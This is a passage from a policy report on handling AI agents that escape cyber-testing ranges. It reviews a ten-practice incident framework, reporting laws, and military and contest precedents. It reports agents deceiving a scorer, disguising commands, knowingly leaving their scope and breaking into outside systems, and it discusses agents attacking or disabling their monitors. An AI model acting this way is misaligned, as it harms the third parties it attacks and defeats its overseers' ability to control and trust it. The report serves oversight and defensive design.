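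Outside auditors should assess the controls and monitoring. Before a run begins or resumes, the organisation should assess the risks, and senior leaders should be satisfied with them. This guards against an uninformed restart like OpenAI's on 7 July. One assessment can cover several runs. This saves time, but the assessment could miss a network setting that changed in one of them. "Satisfied" is also a weak test, because leaders under pressure to release a model may be satisfied too easily.

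The agencies recommend drills to rehearse detection, response, recovery and reporting, but do not specify how often to hold them or what a good result would be. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a more exact exercise, the stand-down drill. While its agents are working as a team, the organisation tells them to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any system and are no longer doing anything. The drill gives a clear pass or fail, and the organiser could easily add a time limit.

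### Watching the agents and protecting the monitors

Under Practice 3, the organiser should define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, then watch for departures from them. According to National Law Review, monitoring should cover the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and should include the agent's reasoning and outputs. Monitoring one layer can catch problems that monitoring another misses. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents warned that conventional monitoring may miss a planted instruction or a change in a model's behaviour. But in Irregular's case, an ordinary network log could have revealed the problem.

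The agencies also suggest "canaries", which are traps that an agent should never touch if it stays within its limits. An organiser might place a fake password on a machine outside the range and set an alarm to go off if anyone uses it. This would help detect an escaped agent, but only if the agent came across the trap.

Practice 4 also protects the monitors. The organiser keeps agents away from the monitoring software and its logs, has people and AI systems attack the monitors, and treats any text from an agent as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Such attacks are a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their commands and set out to deceive a scorer.

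Human reviewers alone could not carry out this work at current volumes. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the amount of data had led developers to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, according to Johnson. The agencies' approach of testing the monitors is more practical than asking people to read everything. But the organiser still has to decide how many attacks a monitor may miss before it is unfit for use, and the published summaries of practice 4 include no such figure.

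### Stopping, investigating and starting again

Practice 5 covers preserving evidence after an incident. The agencies recommend that the organiser keep as much as an investigation requires of the model's weights, its intermediate versions, the test environment and the logs, including records of actions that the controls rejected. The logs should be time-stamped and hard to alter. These records matter more for AI than for ordinary software because a model may behave differently in a repeat test, so investigators cannot count on reproducing the incident.

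People should verify the important facts, and any AI model used for cross-checking should come from a different model family. Using a different family would reduce the risk that Wijk and colleagues took when they had GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of its own attack, though models from two developers may still share a blind spot. The organiser must also check similar agents for the same conduct, since the first agent to trigger an alarm may not be the only one involved.

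Prompts and tool records can contain private information, and participants in the May workshop noted the tension between protecting it and preserving it for investigators. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the practice of keeping these records with their retention and privacy rules before an incident. Its summary of the practice mentions no retention period. Anthropic discovered its April break-in in July, so a tester that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the evidence.

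Practice 6 covers shutting down the activity and repairing the damage. Software should stop the affected run automatically and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should also cover control failures and monitors that break down or show signs of tampering. A strict organiser would therefore stop a run whenever its monitor stopped working, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. This would waste some time, but if runs continued without a monitor, an agent would have a reason to disable it.

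The organiser then cancels any credentials the agent accessed, rebuilds the affected systems and removes backdoors and hidden communication channels. These steps guard against the agent returning after the first repair. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions a time limit for stopping the agents. A limit would have been useful at OpenAI, where responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs.

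Practice 7 covers the restart. The organiser should rebuild from versions known to be sound, fix or report the flaws the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies suggest replaying the agent's actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them. This is close to a real test of compliance, but it covers only the route the agent took before, and a capable agent may find another. The organiser should also record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, so that a later investigator can see who accepted it.

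When an incident happens during training, the organiser must design the recovery so that it neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes future misconduct harder to detect. The agencies call this "training-safe recovery". For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it leaving the sandbox, the model may learn to stay inside, or it may learn to leave without alerting the monitor. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell which of these the model has learned. Repairing an ordinary server involves no real equivalent of this problem.

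### Telling victims, the government and the public

Under practice 8, organisers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including systems used only to reach another target. In OpenAI's case, this would include the storage platform that the agents misused on the way. Organisers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, and lessons with the other companies involved in the test. Otherwise, a victim may repair one server and miss the credentials that the agent stole from another.

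The agencies set no deadline for telling victims, as far as the published summaries show. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* describes how an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June. Services Australia, the agency concerned, heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Part of that time may have passed before OpenAI knew, so a deadline should run from discovery. Stolen credentials are often useful to an attacker only until the owner learns of the theft, which is a strong reason to measure the delay in hours.

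In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned against reporting timelines too short for thorough analysis in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The slides also separate reporting, which informs an authority, from response, which contains the damage. That distinction weakens the warning in the case of victims, who need to know at once which of their systems an agent entered but can wait to learn why.

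Under practice 9, organisers first meet their legal duties to notify the government, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as any system it compromised, because ordinary cyber reporting might miss an agent that deceives its monitor but breaks into nothing. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. Shared near-miss reports would help replace such guesses with a count.

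Practice 10 calls for sharing details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Early disclosure helps other testers avoid an error that one company has already found. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that Google notified US federal authorities and the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered, but cited the fact that the model had stopped as a reason for not publishing. An agent that stops after breaking in has still caused a control incident, so the fact that it stopped is a better reason to rate the incident as less severe than to keep it secret. Google could still claim to have followed the practice, because the company decides what is appropriate.

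### A test machine left online by mistake

The break-ins that began on Irregular's machines are a good test of the document because they had a simple cause. The table applies the relevant practices to such a case. The last column is a judgement about who can act, assuming a testing firm runs the machines and a developer supplies the model.

| Measure | Practice | Likely effect | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
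| Allowlist and gateway | 1 | Prevents contact with real companies | Testing firm |
| Testing the controls before use | 1 | Reveals the open connection | Testing firm; developer can demand proof |
| Accurate statement of scope | 1 | Makes an attack less likely | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Network monitoring | 3 | Detects the first outside connection | Testing firm |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | 3 | May detect an attack in progress | Either |
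| Automatic shutdown | 6 | Limits the damage | Testing firm; developer can withdraw the model |
| Preserved logs | 5 | Helps to find earlier cases | Both |
| Checks before a restart | 7 | Prevents a repetition | Both |
| Notice to victims and other customers | 8 | Limits further harm | Both |

The allowlist is the strongest of these measures because it can work even when everyone is wrong about whether the machines are online. If a standard build had blocked all outside addresses until someone added them to a list, the mistaken belief that Irregular's machines were offline would have done no harm. Network monitoring would have been the next best protection, because Mythos 5 had to find an email provider and register an account before it could publish its malicious package. An alarm on the first outside connection would have left time to stop it.

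Both measures depend mainly on the testing firm. A developer with excellent controls in its own laboratory could still send its model to a badly configured machine elsewhere. The developer can protect itself by asking for the result of a connection test before each run, reading the transcripts as they arrive, and cutting off access to the model when something looks wrong.

The document's definitions use the term "operator" without defining it, so they do not help much in dividing the work. When Anthropic writes the prompt and Irregular runs the machine, either could be the operator, and each could assume that the other was checking the network. Participants in the May workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. For a cyber drill, the contract should name one company to verify the network and one person who can stop the run.

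### Reporting duties that are binding

Practice 9 refers organisers to their legal obligations, which are narrower than the voluntary practices. The main state law in force, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

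Most of the Californian triggers involve serious harm. They include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These thresholds help explain why Californian officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify.

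New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice for meeting this requirement, signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

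US cyber-incident rules focus on the victim. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, would require companies in 16 sectors to report their own substantial incidents, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. An incident could be substantial if it caused a serious loss of confidentiality, significantly disrupted operations or seriously affected safety. CISA has estimated that the rule could cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*.

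| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
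| CIRCIA | Covered critical-infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Not in force; final rule under White House review on 11 November |

Until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, most private organisations can choose whether to report to CISA, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. Some have other reporting duties. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, while listed companies have four days to make a disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The four days start when a company determines that an incident is material to investors, and a break-in at a stranger's small website would rarely be material to a company the size of Google.

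None of these US rules would have worked well for the break-ins that began at Irregular. Nothing in the published accounts suggests death, injury or damage on the scale that California requires. The cyber rules would rely on the victims to report, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period would start only once a company reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. A prompt voluntary warning from the tester under practice 8 would give the company that belief, and so could trigger its binding duty to report.

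Congress is also considering a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. For cyber drills, a better trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whatever the damage. The people running the test know their agents' instructions and can recognise such access sooner than a small company can.

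### Criticism and NIST's next steps

*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes the document as a checklist of existing protection methods, with none that are fundamentally new. That is mostly right for practice 1, since security engineers have used allowlists and restricted access for decades. The agencies say they build on NIST's cybersecurity framework and incident guidance. The criticism is less fair to the advice on recovery during training and on models that attack their monitors.

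Other critics cited by Johnson think that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known outside evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not hire established incident-response firms. Practice 2 recommends independent auditors but does not specify who is qualified. An attack like the one on Hugging Face calls for both an incident-response firm, which would know how to trace stolen credentials across a network, and an evaluator like METR, which has more experience judging why a model acted as it did.

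NIST plans to add detail in several later publications. In Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop, it proposes updating Special Publication 800-61, the government's main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST is also considering changing its guidance on logs to cover events in a model's lifecycle and evidence for investigators. It wants to continue the discussions in Task Group 8 and set up a community of interest on AI incidents, whose work could include tabletop exercises.

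MeriTalk reports that the plan sets no deadlines. The severity scores should come first, because the agencies say that some of the ten practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until the scores exist, each tester has to decide for itself which incidents are serious enough for those practices to apply.

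## Military exercises and machine hacking contests

Several of the agencies' practices assume that an organiser has decided in advance who may attack what and who can stop the attack. Armed forces have made such decisions for decades, with very different results. In 1997, the US military had a team of its own hackers attack networks it was using. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn builds separate networks and attacks those instead. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two contests in which programs attacked or repaired software without human help.

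### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises in which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer, tested how the military plans for and handles a crisis. The 1997 edition ran from 9 to 13 June. According to a declassified briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, it was the first large exercise to test the response to an attack on the country's information infrastructure. A red team from the NSA played hackers trying to force a change in US policy on behalf of North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Officials from several agencies made up the blue team.

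For a long time the public knew of only two parts of the Eligible Receiver 97 exercise, an attack on infrastructure and an attack on military networks. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) used newly released records to describe a third part, which involved physical attacks.

| Target | How the organisers ran the attack | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power and telephone systems | Simulated, using weaknesses that experts had assessed | Power cuts and overloaded emergency lines in several US cities |
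| Military computer networks | Real intrusions | Changed data, interrupted email, blocked services |
| People and places | Role play and invented reports | A hijacked ship, hostages at satellite tracking stations |

Early press coverage blurred the line between real and simulated attacks. *Computer hackers could disable military* (Gertz, 1998) reported that the hackers had gained access to the systems controlling the whole country's power grid. But a defence official explained in the same article that the hackers never ran those attacks. They showed referees the attacks and the structure of the grid's controls, and the referees agreed that the attacks would have worked. The briefing supports the official's account. The exercise therefore demonstrated that the NSA could break into the Pentagon's networks, but its claim about the power grid rested on expert opinion.

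*A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) reports that most participants had no advance notice of the exercise. The lawyers did know about it. Richard Marshall, then a senior lawyer at the NSA, recalls in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that he had to convince the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department, and later Attorney General Janet Reno, that the exercise would not bring down the internet, break any law or publicly reveal weaknesses. The NSA's security staff evidently did not know, because they questioned Marshall as a possible spy.

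The exercise was less secret once it began. The Joint Staff set up a round-the-clock team on 9 June and asked all participants for their contacts' phone numbers, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation for No-Notice Interoperability Exercise* (1997). The organisers also put the word "EXERCISE" three times on scenario slides such as *Eligible Receiver 97 Assessment* so that nobody would mistake an invented hijacking for a real one, but the intrusions carried no such label.

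The red team could use only publicly available software and could not exploit secret flaws. *Nervous System*, an article by the consultancy BRG, attributes this to a law that barred the NSA from using its specialised tools inside the country. The restriction also made the result more alarming, because any competent attacker could have had the same tools. Testers cannot restrict an AI agent in quite the same way, because they can leave a tool out of the harness but can't remove the model's knowledge. OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws by themselves.

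The team was small, with 25 people according to Kaplan (2016) in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* and 50 to 75 according to Gertz. It targeted the National Military Command Center, the Defense Logistics Agency and four major commands, and Security Magazine claims it gained full control of computers on more than 35 government networks. Many military computers had "password" as their password. FBI agents helped look for the intruders but found only one of several NSA groups. According to Martelle, Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it had.

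William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, recalls in Security Magazine that the exercise also uncovered real spies in the networks, and that most people reacted with disbelief. The declassified briefing's main observations don't mention any spies, so the claim rests on participants' memories. If it is true, it shows why deconfliction has to check each suspicious event separately. A defender who attributed everything odd to the exercise would have left the spies alone.

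### What the exercise cost and changed

The exercise attacked real networks, and Sobczak reports that fully restoring them took months. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of Joint Staff slides from about the beginning of July, shows that systems were still being restored almost three weeks after the exercise. By then the NSA had given 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs the military's networks, and it expected to hand over the rest by 1 August.

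The defenders did get help quickly. The slides list technical briefings and visits to the affected commands from 23 June, ten days after the exercise ended. Services Australia waited 84 days just to hear that an OpenAI agent had got around the restrictions on its portal. Help probably came faster in 1997 because the attackers and the victims belonged to the same department and somebody had planned the follow-up, with goodwill playing little part.

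In February 1998, intruders got into military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The Pentagon feared preparations for a coordinated attack linked to operations in the Gulf, but the culprits were two 16-year-old boys in California, possibly with a foreign mentor. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* concluded that the case confirmed the exercise's findings from eight months earlier, including the lack of an effective warning system. In December 1998 the Pentagon created its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the new command, but the February intrusions also contributed.

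The exercise gave no part to some people who would have mattered in a real crisis. Major General Michael Byron of the Marine Corps complained that the script had no role for the Joint Staff's policy planners, and only four of their officers were extensively involved. Byron adds in *Observation Report* that someone who tried to explain the policy implications of a larger attack was told they were irrelevant to the exercise. AI testers could make a similar mistake if they rehearse only with engineers. At OpenAI, the staff on call saw the June alarm, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board.

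AI testers could usefully adopt the practice of using referees. If an agent's next step would reach beyond the range, the agent could submit a plan instead of acting, and an expert could judge whether the plan would work. A model could then get credit for devising an attack on an open-source project without anyone publishing malware. The judgement would be less reliable than a real attempt, since a plausible plan might fail at the first firewall.

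The larger problem is that a referee depends on the agent to stop and submit its plan. The NSA's hackers were officials under a chain of command, and Marshall says they knew the legal limits and strictly followed them. OpenAI's agents knowingly left their scope, so a drill with a referee would also need a network that blocks agents from doing so.

Consent was also much simpler in 1997, because the Defense Department owned the networks its red team broke into. But according to Gertz, the attackers connected through commercial internet providers and hopped between computers in several countries. An AI tester who copied that part of the exercise would also involve outsiders.

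Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, told Sobczak that when a red team wins a military exercise too quickly, the organisers often restart it with "one hand behind red's back" so that everyone else can continue training. That is reasonable if hundreds of people are waiting to practise something else, but someone who reads only the final report may not learn how badly the first attempt went. AI testers who restart runs or adjust the range should report the earlier attempts along with the final score.

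### Certified red teams and deconfliction

The Defense Department now requires its red teams to be certified and accredited before they attack its networks. The NSA certifies that a team is competent, and Cyber Command accredits it, which gives it permission to operate on military networks. ExecutiveGov describes such a team as a multidisciplinary group authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attacks on a particular mission or capability.

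The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8585.01* has governed its cyber red teams since January 2024. It defines the teams' scope and authority, sets up processes to check their skills, and covers which missions take priority, how teams avoid being confused with real attackers, and how they report what they find. It also makes named officials responsible for assessing the risks of each test and of the teams themselves. The department wrote it to fill gaps in its earlier guidance, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024).

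An older problem was that certifying red teams did not ensure that anyone fixed the vulnerabilities they found. HSToday reported that the department's inspector general found its handling of these vulnerabilities haphazard, and that senior officials agreed to require reports on what the department's components had done about them.

Deconfliction requires someone to keep a list of every red team's planned activity. If too many defenders have the list, the exercise no longer tests whether they can detect an attack. The usual compromise is to share the list with only a few trusted people on the defending side.

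The military has extended this arrangement to commercial companies through their contracts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires contracts with cloud providers to allow independent, realistic testing by a certified and accredited red team. The contracts must also set the boundaries for security work and include procedures for reporting cyber incidents and acknowledging the reports. A provider that notices an intrusion has therefore already agreed to such tests and knows whom to notify. In July 2026, Hugging Face had not agreed to such tests and did not know whom to notify.

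For AI drills, it makes more sense to certify the organisation that runs the test than the agent. People's skills change slowly, but a developer can replace a model with a much stronger version within a month, and the same model can behave differently with another prompt. An examiner could check whether a testing firm isolates its networks, monitors its agents and can stop them at any hour. If such certificates had existed, Anthropic and OpenAI could have asked Irregular for one, although they would still have needed to check the particular machines.

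The Pentagon can enforce its certification scheme because it can keep uncertified teams off its own networks. Nobody can keep them off the internet, so a voluntary certificate for AI testers would depend on developers refusing to hire firms without one. That is plausible, since only a few companies buy these tests and several of them have recently been embarrassed.

An AI agent also makes the list of planned activity harder to maintain. A human team can register its addresses before it starts and report any changes, but an agent may switch to Tor in the middle of a run, as AISI's agent did.

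### Locked Shields

Locked Shields is an exercise in which people face cyberattacks without endangering real services. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised it every year since 2010, when four nations took part. The latest edition ran from 21 to 24 April 2026, according to CZ DEFENCE's *NÚKIB as part of the Polish-Czech team placed fourth in Locked Shields* (2026). More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

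Participants in Locked Shields 2026 included organisers, attackers and 16 multinational blue teams of defenders. Dividing all the participants among the blue teams would give about 250 members each, so the actual average was lower. The joint team of Latvia and Singapore won, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026) by LMT, a Latvian telecoms company that supplied seven of the defenders. A Swedish-French team came third, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish-French team on the podium at Locked Shields* (2026).

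Each blue team defends the kinds of systems a country depends on, such as energy grids, air defence and government networks, while a live red team tries to break in. The organisers added an election system in 2026. The teams also deal with the press, legal questions, forensic work and decisions by national leaders, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Besides the usual control team, Locked Shields has a green team that builds and maintains the range.

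Blue teams gain points for keeping services running and lose points when attacks succeed, so they can't win by taking everything offline. They also earn points for reports and for the non-technical tasks. The organisers redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025).

This design includes the human defenders that The Last Ones and Zero Energy lacked. A range like the one in Locked Shields could test whether a model can beat people who are trying to remove it from the network, without putting outsiders at risk. It could also test AI defenders fairly, because a defensive agent that blocked every customer along with every attacker would lose points for blocking the customers.

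Range exercises also need precise definitions, and the NSA's (2016) rules of engagement for the red team in its Cyber Defense Exercise include some good ones. The rules class any direct interaction with the defenders' machines, including a scan for open ports, as an active attack. By that definition, Anthropic's research model was already attacking when it scanned roughly 9,000 targets, before it broke into one of them. The rules also count anything that degrades the defenders' machines, "whether deliberately or inadvertently", as a denial of service. This definition is especially useful for AI agents because testers can apply it without working out what the agent intended.

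AI has so far played a modest part in Locked Shields, as far as published accounts show. The 2025 edition included "AI-driven narratives" in its scenario. In March 2026, two engineers took part in the centre's Partners' Run before the main event, and Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* (2026) promises lessons from their "AI experimentation" in defence. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it is not a neutral source on such experiments. In *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that a representative of the centre also linked the most novel lesson of the 2026 edition to AI. None of these accounts describes an AI agent competing as its own team.

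Locked Shields is much too slow and expensive to copy for routine tests. It takes thousands of people and happens once a year, while Irregular's customers expect results in two or three days. Locked Shields also ranks teams against each other, but a developer has to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model could place first out of 16 without crossing it if all the teams were weak. A developer could more realistically run one small exercise with human defenders for each major model and use automated ranges for the other tests.

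Military exercises also differ from machine hacking contests in using a human red team. It can go easier on a team that is about to collapse, and the control team can tell it to stop. An AI red team might attack all 16 networks more evenly, but the organisers would have to keep it from attacking the scoring system, which is usually connected to every network in the exercise.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

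DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest between machines, with no human players. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair their own copies and prove that they could break into their rivals' copies. They could submit repaired programs, filters for network traffic and "proofs of vulnerability", which were small programs that carried out attacks. The organisers' software ran these proofs against the rivals, so the machines never attacked each other directly.

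DARPA used an air gap to separate the contest machines from all outside networks. The programs also ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the contest, which let a program make only seven kinds of request, while Linux allows hundreds. An attack that worked on DECREE would not work on ordinary computers, so even a stolen copy of the results would have done little harm.

Each machine's score for a program in a round came from multiplying three numbers:

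score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the machine's own copy of the program still worked. Security was 2 if no rival had broken into that copy and 1 if any had. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the machine had broken into. A machine that kept its copy working perfectly, kept every rival out, and broke into three of its six rivals would have scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3, out of a possible 4. If it had protected its copy by taking it offline, its availability, and therefore its score, would have been 0.

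Mayhem, a machine built by ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then entered the hacking competition for people at DEF CON the same week and finished last.

AI testers could adopt the separation between writing an attack and running it. The agent would submit its exploit, and a separate program would run it against a fixed target and return the result, so the agent would need no connection to the target. This would work well for benchmarks such as ExploitGym, but badly for a range like The Last Ones, where the agent has to react to what it finds.

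Inventing an operating system is harder to recommend. It removes the danger that an exploit will escape, but a high score on DECREE would be weak evidence that a model can break into a Windows network. Mayhem was also far easier to contain than a modern agent, because its builders had made it for one kind of task. It could not have registered an email account or written to a stranger on GitHub. The air gap mainly kept people from interfering with the contest, but with a general model it also has to keep the contestant from getting out.

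### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software and focused on defence. Seven teams won $2 million each in the 2024 semifinal and advanced to the final (DARPA, 2024). The final's results came out at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction with the systems.

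The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs. The systems had to find the flaws, prove they existed and write patches, with extra credit for speed and accuracy. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that took part, says in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that the systems also had to assess bug reports and match their patches to the right flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team in the final had four hours of cloud computing time for 54 million lines of code.

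Most of the following figures come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*; CyberScoop gives the split between the programming languages C and Java.

| Measure in the final | Result for all seven systems together |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) |
| Real flaws patched | 11, all in Java |
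| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Queries to language models | 1.9 million |
| Total cost | $359,000, including $82,000 for language models |

The systems found one real flaw for every three planted ones, and the organisers had to arrange for the real ones to be disclosed to the software's maintainers. Organisers of an AI drill that uses real products should expect the same, and need to decide beforehand who receives such a flaw, how fast, and who can see it until there is a patch. This matters more in attack drills, because the agent's output may include a working exploit and no repair. In the contest, the systems failed to patch any of the real flaws in C.

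The isolation had to be looser than in 2016 because the systems ran in the cloud and sent 1.9 million queries to language models. They were still safer to run than most hacking agents because their task was to analyse copies of code and submit reports and patches. People can review a patch before installing it, but an attack on a live server takes effect immediately. Testers who want to know whether a model can find flaws could often use this format without using live targets.

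The ban on human interaction also needs changing for an AI drill. In a contest, it stops a team from helping its own system. In a test of a dangerous model, the ban should still cover anyone who might improve the score, but the control team must be free to interrupt the run at any time. Designers can write these as separate rules, and they should say what happens to the score after an interruption, so that nobody hesitates to interrupt the run for fear of spoiling the data.

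DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presents the contest as a demonstration that autonomous systems can secure the open-source software beneath critical infrastructure. The results support a narrower claim, since the seven systems together missed 16 of the 70 planted flaws and left 27 unpatched. They are also weak evidence about any particular language model, because each team spent up to two years building its own system that combined models with older methods of program analysis, and the contest scored the whole system. To compare models, testers would have to run each one in the same harness with the same budget. A frontier developer also needs to know what its model might do outside the assigned task, which the contest's scoring was not meant to measure.

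## Authorised attacks on live systems: penetration tests and bank testing

Companies also pay outsiders to attack the systems that their customers and staff use every day. In an ordinary penetration test, a contract is the main control on the attack. Large banks in Britain and the European Union also undergo secret attacks that last for months and that their supervisors help to plan. Both kinds of test depend on the consent of the target's owner, and a stray AI agent does not have that consent.

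### The contract for a penetration test

In a penetration test, hired specialists look for weaknesses in a client's systems and try to exploit them. Doing this without permission is generally a crime. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, written for tests of British financial firms, tells testers to make sure they have permission for the systems in scope, because otherwise they could breach the Computer Misuse Act. So before they start, testers need written permission from somebody entitled to give it.

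Suppose an online shop hires a testing firm. The permission lists both companies and the test dates. A target list gives the exact addresses of the shop's website, stock database and staff email. The exclusions cover the card-payment page, which belongs to another company, and anything that might take the shop offline on a Saturday. Under the stop conditions, the testers must pause if the site slows down or they find traces of a real intruder. Each company also gives the other a phone number that somebody answers at night.

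A successful tester ends up with the client's passwords, some of its customers' records and a description of how to break in, so the contract also sets rules for handling this evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for bank tests, is a good model. It requires testers to tell the bank which accounts they compromised, securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained, and remove any backdoors and malware. They may not disclose the results or add systems to the scope without permission.

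The same rules require "scope and date kill switches" without defining them. These are presumably checks in the attack software that stop it from running on an unlisted machine or after the last day of the test. An AI agent's harness could use the same check to block any command aimed at an unlisted address, but the agent would have to be unable to edit the check.

The Bank of England asks for the contracts to include clauses on confidentiality and security, scope, and what happens if a problem escalates or disrupts a service. If a scope clause had listed every outside connection of the test machines, Anthropic and Irregular would have had to discuss the one they misunderstood.

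### The arrest at the Iowa courthouse

Even a detailed contract fails if the client cannot authorise everything in it. The Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its security. In September 2019, police caught two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, inside the Dallas County Courthouse shortly after midnight.

The testers had good reason to think they were allowed in the courthouse. Their contract covered physical as well as computer security, and De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that it authorised physical tests at five locations. The rules of engagement expressly allowed lockpicking as long as the testers caused no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

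The two men set off an alarm, deputies arrived, and the men showed their authorisation. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), by the men's lawyer, says that six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. But Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test. The men spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail.

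SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* reports that the client, the Judicial Branch, confirmed it had hired Coalfire but said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. That is hard to reconcile with rules that permitted lockpicking. Perhaps the people who approved the document had read it differently from those who later answered for it. That possibility is a good reason for a senior person at the client to go through the riskiest permissions aloud before signing.

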